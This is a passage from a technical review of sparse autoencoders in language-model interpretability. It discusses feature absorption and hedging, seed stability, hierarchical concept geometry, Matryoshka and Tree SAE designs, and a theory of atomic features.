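Training therefore tilts B's latent toward A. If A were rarer than usual when B is present, training would tilt the latent away from A, and if the two were independent, tilting would not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that negative correlations are very common in language. A latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

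The same calculation applies if A has no latent because the dictionary is too small. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, find that an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are true features merges parts of correlated features, which they call feature hedging. The reconstruction term of the loss causes hedging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. Hedging is more severe in narrower dictionaries and absorption is more common in wider ones, so changing the width can't be expected to fix both.

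In a larger experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, but the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. They also prove that, below the correct L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local optimum, so the mixing is an artifact of the objective and better optimization can't remove it.

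This undermines a standard way of comparing designs, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Below an L0 of 11, researchers using that method would reject the perfect dictionary.

Imperfect optimization also affects the dictionary. An autoencoder kept many wrong latents when its L0 was raised gradually from 2 to 11 during training, although it had recovered every feature when trained at 11 throughout. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 worked.

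"Sparse but Wrong" suggests choosing L0 for a real model by measuring how similar the decoder directions are to one another. When L0 is wrong, latents mix features, which gives many of them common components. Their average similarity should therefore be lowest at the correct L0, as it was in the synthetic data. For Gemma 2 2B, this method gave about the same L0 at which single latents best predicted known properties. The paper concludes that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0.

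The agreement between the two measures is encouraging, but the argument assumes that the model has a definite set of nearly perpendicular features. If many true features have similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured for clusters such as the latents for "the", the set whose latents are least similar to one another may not be the correct one.

### What an encoder can pick out

An encoder's design limits the sets of inputs on which its latents can fire. In the original design, a latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary. If a model represents temperature along one direction, from cold through warm to hot, such a latent can't fire on warm inputs but not cold ones without also firing on hot ones. A TopK latent can fire on warm inputs alone, because a latent for "hot" may displace it from the top $k$ on hot inputs.

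According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), every encoder has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. Its latents can each respond to a single concept only if those assumptions are correct. If they aren't, a latent that fires on both "warm" and "hot" is an artifact of the encoder, and more training or data won't correct it. Someone who knew how the concepts were arranged could design an encoder to suit them.

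Such assumptions also affect the reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. With directions, a reconstruction can lie any distance along them, and a few latents together can cover a whole circle of values. With points, each reconstruction is a weighted average of the points, and the latents mark positions around the circle. Both can describe the same circle, so the two dictionaries could differ here without either being wrong.

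The design also affects how much the seed matters. These are some of the results that Gerasimov and colleagues report for GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in each dictionary:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
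| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 autoencoders agree more across seeds. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues could match 94% of the latents in two small L1 dictionaries for GPT-2.

A likely reason is that the main TopK loss measures only reconstruction error, so two dictionaries that reconstruct equally well with $k$ latents are tied. An L1 penalty breaks most such ties in favor of the dictionary with the lower total activation. But the same preference produces absorption, so an L1 dictionary may have the same gaps each time it is trained. Within TopK, a higher $k$ makes the dictionary less repeatable, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs use an L0 that is too low. Choosing the most repeatable dictionary could therefore mean choosing one that mixes features.

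### Known features that training doesn't find

On synthetic data, researchers can check the latents against the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features present on average, to make the data about as crowded as it might be in a language model. Each autoencoder had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct L0.

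When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs, including JumpReLU and BatchTopK, recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

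So when features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder could learn the correct dictionary, but the other designs did not. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many entries can be active for each input makes training less likely to find alternative representations. If so, the other designs learned incorrect decompositions that still reconstructed the inputs well, so their reconstruction scores did not reveal the error.

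Their features occurred independently. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) added nested features, following an experiment that Lionel Levine had specified in a research agenda on superposition. He aimed to produce a phase diagram, a map of which settings lead an autoencoder to recover the true features and which lead it to merge a parent with its child.

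The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about eight present per input if none were nested. The experiment varied the share of features in parent–child pairs, the L1 penalty and the dictionary size (128, 256 or 512 latents). Levine's agenda contains a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for parent and child together, which is absorption. More nesting should therefore have produced more latents that merge parent and child.

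Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders by the exact protocol, covering ten of the 165 combinations of settings, and 3,300 by a faster, more common method, covering all 165. None recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merger. Reconstruction in the 200 main runs was nearly perfect, but the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent, and recovery required 0.95. In one typical setting, about 115 of 256 latents were active on an input that contained about six features. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase. The amount of nesting made almost no difference, and training twice as long in the most favorable setting raised the typical similarity from 0.727 to 0.729.

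The crowding is probably part of the reason. Because the directions overlap, eight present features with strengths between 1 and 2 give each absent feature a false reading with a standard deviation of about 0.54. An encoder that used the true directions as weights, with a threshold of 1, would therefore fire on about eight absent features per input, as many as are present. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, since TopK recovered nearly everything in the equally crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues. The L1 design that the protocol required may matter just as much.

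Merging is optimal in theory, but training didn't produce it. Plascencia argues that this doesn't show that optimization failed. The proof covers two features and lets each activation take its best value, whereas his autoencoders had 256 features and a simple encoder, and nobody knows the best dictionary for that problem. The 20 runs with each setting ended with losses that agreed to three decimal places. The runs therefore seem more likely to have found many equally good solutions than to have got stuck in different bad ones, though this doesn't settle the question.

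It is also unclear whether language-model dictionaries are in this phase. Almost half of the latents were active in the typical setting above, compared with 59 of about 16,000 in the Gemma Scope dictionary that missed "short". Plascencia's result shows that absorption depends on more than nesting. In his data, at most a few percent of features had a latent close enough to count as a match, so there were hardly any parent latents in which gaps could appear.

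### How much text, and which text

The training sample affects the latents much more than it affects the usual scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with reference versions trained on 500 million. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction came close to the reference after 5 million vectors, but the latents did not. By Paulo and Belrose's strict definition, a BatchTopK dictionary shared 2% of its latents with the reference after 5 million vectors, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. An L1 dictionary shared 28%, 41% and 47%.

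Some of the agreement may come from shared initial weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matching latents, and in two of them both latents have the same index, such as 2782 in each dictionary. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights. One of these pairs had a similarity below 0.2. With different seeds, the overlap would probably be lower.

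The rising match rate shows that a dictionary trained on a small sample would change with more data, so a good reconstruction score isn't a reliable sign that the latents have stopped changing. The match rate doesn't show that the reference is correct, because a second reference trained with another seed would presumably differ from it.

Absorption didn't decrease systematically with more data, and the smaller samples often gave better absorption scores than the reference. This makes it less likely that absorption increases with width in *SAEBench* only because larger dictionaries had less data per latent.

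The choice of vectors matters as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with spread-out samples, which they built by repeatedly adding the vector farthest from those already included. The spread-out samples contained longer vectors (19–29% longer on average for Gemma 2 2B). Reconstruction got worse, but the latents scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons, so a less representative sample can produce a dictionary that is easier to label. Fel and colleagues report that changing 5–10% of the images destabilized their dictionaries about as much as changing the seed.

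### Random directions that score almost as well

If dictionaries differ this much, their latents may depend little on the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by comparing trained autoencoders with versions in which they froze or constrained one randomly initialized part. One version kept the decoder directions at their starting values, and another kept the encoder weights at theirs. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move only while their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed at 0.8 or more. They trained these on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents.

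The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as full training on most tests. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predict firing, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting a known property from a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a subject without changing others. It explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for full training.

Calling these directions "random" is misleading, however, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it has learned. That is large in 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. For comparison, latent 1085, which supplies the "starts with S" direction for "short", has a similarity of only 0.12 with that direction. The completely frozen decoder is a fairer control. It did clearly worse than full training on some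 tests (0.58 for explained variance and 0.57–0.62 for editing), but matched it on predicting a known property at one sparsity level, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues think that, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given property by chance.

They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems right. The results show that trained latents could be artifacts to a considerable extent and still pass the tests, not that they are artifacts. Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing when they found easily labeled latents in a model with shuffled weights.

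Recurrence across seeds is a stricter test than label scores of whether latents reflect what a model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Latents from the random model could still get high scores for their labels, but few of them recurred from one seed to the next. A large share of the latents from the trained model did recur, so those latents must depend partly on what the model learned.

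## Whether splitting follows the hierarchy of concepts

Some latents recur from one training run to the next, so the splits among them may follow something in the model. The obvious candidate is the way concepts nest, as labradors are dogs and dogs are animals. A small dictionary might describe text in terms of animals, a larger one in terms of dogs, and a still larger one in terms of labradors. On this view, researchers should expect splitting when they enlarge a dictionary, and splitting is no more evidence against "dog" being a concept than the existence of the word "labrador" is.

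The hierarchy view is testable. If it is right, splits should nest, so that each narrow latent fires only on inputs that one broader latent covers. The splits should match taxonomies that people drew up without reference to any sparse autoencoder. They should recur when researchers change the random seed or the training text, because the concepts stay the same. The model should also treat the narrower categories differently from one another, as the one-layer model studied by Bricken and colleagues did when it predicted different words after "the" in algebra and in machine learning.

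Earlier results only partly support this. The links Bricken and colleagues drew between dictionaries of different sizes did not form a tree, and only about half the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries recurred in nearly every run.

### Hierarchies in a model's word vectors

The view also assumes that models represent hierarchies. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for them in the last layer. There, the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed vector for that token, called its unembedding vector.

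In their definition, a direction represents "animal" only if adding it to the activation vector makes words for animals more likely and leaves the odds between kinds of animal unchanged. A direction that also favored mammals over birds would stand for a mixture of two concepts. The animal vector must therefore be at right angles to whatever separates mammals from other animals:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

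The vector for "mammal" is then the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Chanin and colleagues built their synthetic data the same way, with input $\mathbf{p}$ when only the parent is present and $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$ when the child is present too.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, the predecessor of Gemma 2 2B, using WordNet, a database that links English words for specific things to words for more general ones. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories and estimated a vector for each from 70% of its words. The projections of the held-out 30% onto this vector were close to the expected value of 1, while those of random words were close to 0. After they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the projections of the held-out words were also close to 0. So the vector for a category fits words that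 were not used to estimate it.

They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from one category to another. The table gives the mean change in the logit difference between two words, one from each category, and the standard deviation over such pairs.

| Direction added | Change between these two categories | Change for a finer contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
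| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The finer contrasts change little on average, but the contrasts between individual pairs can change substantially. A shift of 1.2 changes the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile by a factor of about three. These changes are the same for every text because the activation vector cancels out of the difference. They depend on how the unembedding vectors are positioned relative to one another, so they don't show whether the earlier layers ever produce such a shift.

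Finally, Park and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each parent's vector and the child's vector minus the parent's. It was close to 0 throughout the noun hierarchy, as predicted, but far from 0 when they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen category.

### Made-up categories and word counts

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so right angles are easy to find there. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to an earlier version of the work. It reports the same pattern for five nonsense categories, each of about a hundred random objects, and for real categories in a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

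The objection turns on a preliminary step called whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors spread equally in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, and then any invented hierarchy passes the test. Take perpendicular vectors $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ of length 1 for three tokens, an invented category that contains all three, and a subcategory that contains only the first. If each category's vector is the average of its tokens,

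$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}) \cdot \big(\mathbf{a} - \tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})\big) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

(The post uses the sum of the tokens, which gives −2, but the argument works with the average instead.) Gemma 2B has 2,048 dimensions and far more tokens than that, so the result would hold only approximately in that model.

The later version of Park and colleagues' paper has a control that answers much of this. The product above is zero because token $\mathbf{a}$ enters both averages, so they estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, which meant parent and child no longer shared all their words. The cosine then fell to about −0.2 for shuffled vectors but stayed near 0 for real ones. Nonsense categories should produce a drop of roughly that size. For example, if all word vectors were perpendicular and a child had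 a quarter of its parent's words, plain averages would give about −0.16. The cosine doesn't drop for real categories because their words share a direction, so it matters little which words are sampled. The near-zero cosine was weak evidence alone, but together with the held-out words it is good evidence that the last layer reflects WordNet's hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace this geometry to how often words appear near each other. "Tree" occurs near "plant" more often, relative to chance, than near "organism", and the association between two words generally weakens with their distance in WordNet. They derive how word vectors should be arranged from this regularity alone.

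Their example is a tree of seven words, in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". They fit the association at distance $d$ as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$. Each direction's eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along it. With this fit, the eigenvalue is about 2.71 for the direction that separates plants from animals, and about 1.80 for the directions that separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The first is larger because the contrast adds up over six words instead of two. Ranked by eigenvalue, broad distinctions therefore come before finer ones, which is the order the hierarchy view predicts for a growing dictionary.

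Nava and Wyart then sampled many trees of 15 words. The leading directions matched the predicted ones much better than in a shuffled control, both for simple word vectors and for Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Vectors built from the fitted decay alone also reproduced the nearly right angles between a parent and its child's refinement. So the hierarchy in the last layer is real, but it could arise without any mechanism dedicated to categories. The model may still use the hierarchy, since structure learned from word counts can be useful, but the geometry alone doesn't show that it does.

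Sparse autoencoders are usually applied to middle layers, which Park and colleagues' method doesn't reach. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to those layers and to names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", an instance of "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart, the paper finds that a linear transformation can predict the representation of a general concept from that of a specific one.

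Park and colleagues argue that autoencoder entries for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would have very similar directions and be hard to disentangle, whereas entries for "animal" and for what distinguishes mammals and birds from other animals would separate cleanly. An ordinary autoencoder won't learn the second set, because its training penalizes two active latents more than one. Several research groups have therefore changed the training.

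### Nested losses

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their design after Russian nesting dolls. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes, for instance the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each of these groups has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from the latents after it. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes, the loss is

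$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2,$$

plus a term that discourages dead latents. In the language-model experiments, BatchTopK enforces the sparsity.

The synthetic parent and child show why this works against absorption. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first group and the child's is not. On an input $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{c}$, the first reconstruction has an error of 1 if the parent latent fires, and 2 if it does not fire because of absorption. Such inputs make up 5% of the data, so absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss. It also reduces activation by 0.03 units, which lowers the loss by only 0.0003 with the earlier $\lambda$ of 0.01.

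Bussmann and colleagues studied a language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, they found one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had latents for "Lily" and "Sue" as well as a general latent for female words without these gaps.

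On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, a sparse autoencoder trained with five nested groups of latents had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. On average, it needed one latent per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Its reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance (70%, compared with 72% for BatchTopK), and training took about 50% longer.

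Another problem, which doesn't show up in the reconstruction score, is that the first group is prone to feature hedging because it is a small dictionary. In the synthetic example, if the first group had only the parent's latent and nothing else in the loss mattered, the best direction for that latent would be about $\mathbf{p} + 0.24\,\mathbf{c}$ (with the offset at zero). The later groups pull it back towards $\mathbf{p}$, because the extra $\mathbf{c}$ is wrong whenever the parent occurs alone. In their own synthetic test, Bussmann and colleagues found a close match to the true directions, with small overlaps between them.

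The hierarchy in a Matryoshka dictionary is a ranking of groups of latents. The loss does not connect the latent for "Lily" to the latent for female words, and researchers choose the boundaries between groups. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training also does not guarantee that the same latents recur across runs or sparsity levels. Lower absorption is therefore not evidence for the prediction about recurrence.

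### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead of the loss. They start from a looser version of Park and colleagues' geometry, which they call conditional orthogonality. Directions at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, but siblings, such as "labrador" and "poodle", may overlap. (This asks for more than Park and colleagues proved, since it covers any two concepts at different levels, whether or not one falls under the other.)

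Overlapping siblings are a problem for an ordinary encoder, which computes all latents at once. If the directions for labradors and poodles have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a labrador of strength 1 gives the poodle latent an input of 0.6. Costa and colleagues use an older algorithm called matching pursuit, which proceeds in steps:

1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation vector.
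2. Set its activation to that dot product and subtract its contribution from the vector.
3. Repeat with whatever is left, up to a fixed number of steps.

After the labrador latent's contribution is subtracted, the poodle latent's input is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. The remainder is always perpendicular to the direction chosen last, so the next latent has to capture something new. Costa and colleagues report that, on synthetic trees with different degrees of similarity between siblings, this was the only design tested, Matryoshka included, that preserved the structure both within and across levels.

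The advantage didn't hold for absorption in a language model. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained several designs, each with about 24,000 latents, on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but it was clearly worse than plain TopK on both absorption and splitting, and its latents were harder to interpret.

The selection rule probably explains this. Suppose a dictionary has latents along $\mathbf{p}$, $\mathbf{c}$ and the merged direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$. Their dot products with the input $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$ are 1, 1 and 1.41. Matching pursuit selects the merged latent first because its dot product is largest, which leaves no remainder for the parent latent to reconstruct. Matching pursuit keeps siblings apart, but it favors a single specific latent, as the sparsity penalty does.

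### A tree inside the dictionary

Researchers usually call one latent the parent of another if it fires on nearly all the inputs on which the other fires, a criterion Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. They show that this criterion is too weak. One latent in their dictionaries fired on about 20% of tokens, for no reason they could interpret, so it counted as the parent of many unrelated latents. Another fired mainly on expressions of time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". Two of its supposed children were more specialized latents for time, but a third fired on words like "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was also weakly active on those words, so its coverage of the political latent was perfect.

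They therefore add a reconstruction condition. A linear probe learns to predict when the child fires, and its weights give a direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ for the child's concept. The score is

$$S = \min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big),$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept. If the probe's direction for labradors is $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{2}$, a "dog" latent along $\mathbf{p}$ and a "labrador" latent along $\mathbf{c}$ both score 0.71. The time latent scores much lower for the political one. An absorbed pair meets this condition, since the specific latent contains the general direction, but it fails on coverage because the general latent is silent.

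Tree SAE builds both conditions into the dictionary. Each latent has a place in a tree and can fire only if its parent does, which satisfies the coverage condition. A nested loss like Matryoshka's trains each level to improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it, which pushes parent and child to both contribute to the reconstruction. During training, an algorithm periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to other parents.

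Cao and colleagues sampled parent features and looked up their children. They counted a pair as hierarchical if the parent's and child's directions were both among the five in the dictionary closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. They roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, but reconstructed better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time.

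The rigid structure also leaves more dead latents than other designs do, and some pairs in the tree still violate the reconstruction condition. Gating is a further risk because when a general latent fails to fire on one of its instances, no latent below it can fire either. In an ordinary dictionary, a specific latent would fill that gap.

### Cases that don't fit a tree

The latent for "short" is a child of the latent for words that start with "S", and the latent for "Lily" is a child of the latent for female words. Whether these examples support the hierarchy view depends on what a concept is. Zhang and colleagues contrast a Platonic view, on which a concept is an abstract entity that exists independently of its instances, with a class-nominalist view, on which it is the set of its instances. They place interpretability research closer to the second view because researchers judge latents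 by the examples that activate them. If concepts are sets, every subset is a child of the larger set. "Short" then falls under "starts with S" just as "labrador" falls under "dog", and even a split between words with a rare typo and words without one would follow the hierarchy.

The prediction about independent taxonomies is harder to meet, and such cases fit it poorly. WordNet classifies things by meaning and has no category for words that start with "S". No taxonomy of names would single out "Lily" and "Sue", which presumably have their own latents because they are common in children's stories. Most of the evidence that the new designs reduce absorption in language models also concerns first letters. It shows that a dictionary can keep a general latent alongside specific ones, but not whether the specific ones follow a taxonomy of kinds.

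Combinations are also hard to fit into a tree, because they have more than one parent. A "blue square" latent belongs under both "blue" and "square", and Einstein belongs under both "German" and "scientist". In a Tree SAE each latent has exactly one parent, so Einstein can be placed under only one of them. WordNet isn't a tree either. Nava and Wyart turned it into one by keeping a single parent for each word, chosen to make the tree as deep as possible, and leaving out words that were ambiguous within their vocabulary.

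Zhang and colleagues propose a structure in which a concept can have several parents. They pair a set of latents with the set of inputs that activate all of them, and require each set to be as large as the other permits. These pairs form a lattice when ordered by inclusion, and a pair can sit below several others. Blue squares would appear as the inputs that activate both "blue" and "square", below each of them, without a latent of their own. Combined concepts can therefore fit into a hierarchy if it doesn't have to be a tree. But the lattice is based on which inputs activate the latents, and it may not follow human categories.

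The view that splitting follows the hierarchy of concepts is hardest to defend when the SAE's design supplies the hierarchy. A Tree SAE produces a tree whatever the data. Its algorithm gives more places for children to parents with a larger accumulated loss, meaning those that fire often or reconstruct badly, and this has no direct connection with how many kinds a concept has. The reconstruction condition is only a partial safeguard. For example, a model might represent colors and shapes independently, while the tree puts a latent for squares below "blue". Because of the gate, this latent would fire only on blue squares. A probe for its activity would find a direction that mixes "blue" and "square", and both latents would score 0.71. The pair would meet the condition for parent and child, although the model has no category of blue squares and the tree would need another latent for squares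 under every other color.

The probe's target is also the child latent's own activity, so the probe can show that two latents share a direction but not that the child is a category for the model. Cao and colleagues also train Tree SAEs to meet the same conditions they later use to score them, so part of the Tree SAEs' lead on that score comes from the training. Synthetic data with independent features would be a useful control, because any parent–child pairs found there would come from the method's design.

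### Whether "dog" contains "animal"

The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis distinguish two models of how concepts can be structured. On the containment model, "dog" has "animal" as a literal part, so anyone who thinks of a dog also uses the concept "animal". On the inferential model, "dog" stands in a special relation to "animal" that licenses the inference from "dog" to "animal", but a person can think of a dog without making that inference.

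Whether a dictionary resembles the containment model or the inferential model of concepts depends on how it divides up the activation vector. An absorbed latent looks like containment. The direction of latent 1085, for "short", includes some of the "starts with S" direction, so adding the latent to a reconstruction also adds some of that direction. Separate latents look more like the inferential model, with "dog" and "animal" as distinct entries that regularly fire together. But if the vector is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$, one dictionary can write it as a single term and another as two terms with the same sum. The "animal" component is present in either case, as we would expect under the containment model.

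Under the inferential model, the vector for "dog" would have no "animal" component, and later layers could infer that a dog is an animal when the text calls for it. A dictionary trained on a language model that worked this way would have a "dog" latent that fires while the "animal" latent doesn't, the same firing pattern that absorption produces. The decoder directions would differ, because an absorbing "dog" latent includes the "animal" direction and this one wouldn't. A linear probe on the activations could test for the "animal" component without a dictionary.

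A vector can contain a component that isn't part of the concept in the philosophers' sense. For example, the model may have inferred "animal" from "dog" in an early layer and stored the result in the vector. The linear transformation from specific to general concepts could either perform this inference or extract a component that was already there, so it doesn't show whether the general concept is part of the specific one.

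Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by removing the "animal" component from the vector for "dog" at one layer and then questioning the model. If it still classed dogs as animals, later layers must be able to derive this from the rest of the vector, as in the inferential model. If it failed at that but still answered that dogs bark, the model would be storing "animal" alongside "dog" as information it can lose separately. If it could no longer handle dogs at all, the containment model would fit best. The ablation of "short" gives part of such a result, because the model relied on the general direction to name the first letter, but that test concerned only spelling. The experiment would work with either kind of dictionary or with none, as long as researchers had found the direction to remove.

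## Evidence for features that persist as dictionaries grow

Shi and colleagues point out that when two dictionaries of different sizes disagree, the larger one may list more of the same units, or the change of size may alter what counts as a unit. The results of Leask and colleagues suggested that size alters the units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg of Cornell University, makes the strongest case that larger dictionaries list more of the same units. They assume that a model has a definite list of features, work out how dictionaries of different sizes should then resemble one another, and check whether real ones do.

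### A definite list of features

The theory has one postulate, a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. A model turns an input $x$ into a vector

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i,$$

where $M$ is the total number of features and at most $K$ of them have a strength $z_i(x)$ above zero on any input. No strength is negative. The directions must also be far enough apart that different combinations of features give different vectors. Formally, if $A$ is the matrix with the directions as columns, then for some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

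$$\|A\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\|$$

for every list of coefficients $\mathbf{v}$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries. If two combinations of up to $K$ features gave the same vector, $A$ would map their difference to zero, so the difference itself would have to be zero. When $K$ is 2 or more, this excludes a dictionary that has latents for "dog" and for what distinguishes labradors, plus a third latent along the sum of the two.

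From this, Peng and colleagues prove that the list is unique in a fairly strong sense. Any other dictionary that satisfies the same inequality and reproduces every vector exactly must allow at least $K$ active latents per input. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, some input needs at least $2K$ active ones. If it has exactly $M$ latents and a limit of $K$ active ones, it is the original dictionary with its entries reordered. They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems, and they provide computer-checked proofs.

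The theorem requires the features to be "rich": every set of $K$ features must occur together, with strengths so varied that they don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. The colored shapes in the earlier toy case violate this, because red and blue never occur together, and "blue" and "square" always have strength 1. One latent can therefore cover every blue square, and nine combined latents describe every shape with one active latent instead of two. The theorem would rule this out if the features were rich. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" varied independently, one latent would not be enough.

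Nested features also violate the condition, because any text about a labrador is also about a dog. Strictly speaking, every real model violates it, because a model that reads texts of limited length can produce only finitely many vectors, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The uniqueness result therefore describes an idealized model, and the theorem about approximate dictionaries is more useful.

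### Trees and sidewalks

Nobody knows $M$, and researchers' dictionaries are probably much too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues explain what a small dictionary should contain with an example about vocabulary. Suppose you may invent only a few words, and every day you see a tree beside a sidewalk. A single word, "sidewalktree", looks economical. But if a tree is $(1, 0)$ and a sidewalk is $(0, 1)$, a tree on its own takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk":

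$$(1, 1) + (0, -1) = (1, 0).$$

These two entries take up as much of the dictionary as "tree" and "sidewalk" would, and they make descriptions longer. They also can't describe a sidewalk without a tree, since strengths can't be negative. So "tree" and "sidewalk" are better entries, as long as trees and sidewalks sometimes occur apart.

They call the general result the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which feature $i$ is present, and $T(m)$ the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents, with at most $K$ active at once and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible, recovers every feature for which

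$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

"Recovers" means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs. The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and more features are guaranteed to be recovered, starting with the most common.

The proof works with the subspaces that sets of features span. If a dictionary reconstructs scenes with trees and sidewalks well, two of its latents must span nearly the same plane as "tree" and "sidewalk". Similarly, a pair of latents must span nearly the same plane as "tree" and "bench". The two planes meet in the line of "tree", so the two pairs must share a latent that lies close to that line. The argument requires each feature to be absent reasonably often when any other is present, and the strengths to vary enough to fill the plane.

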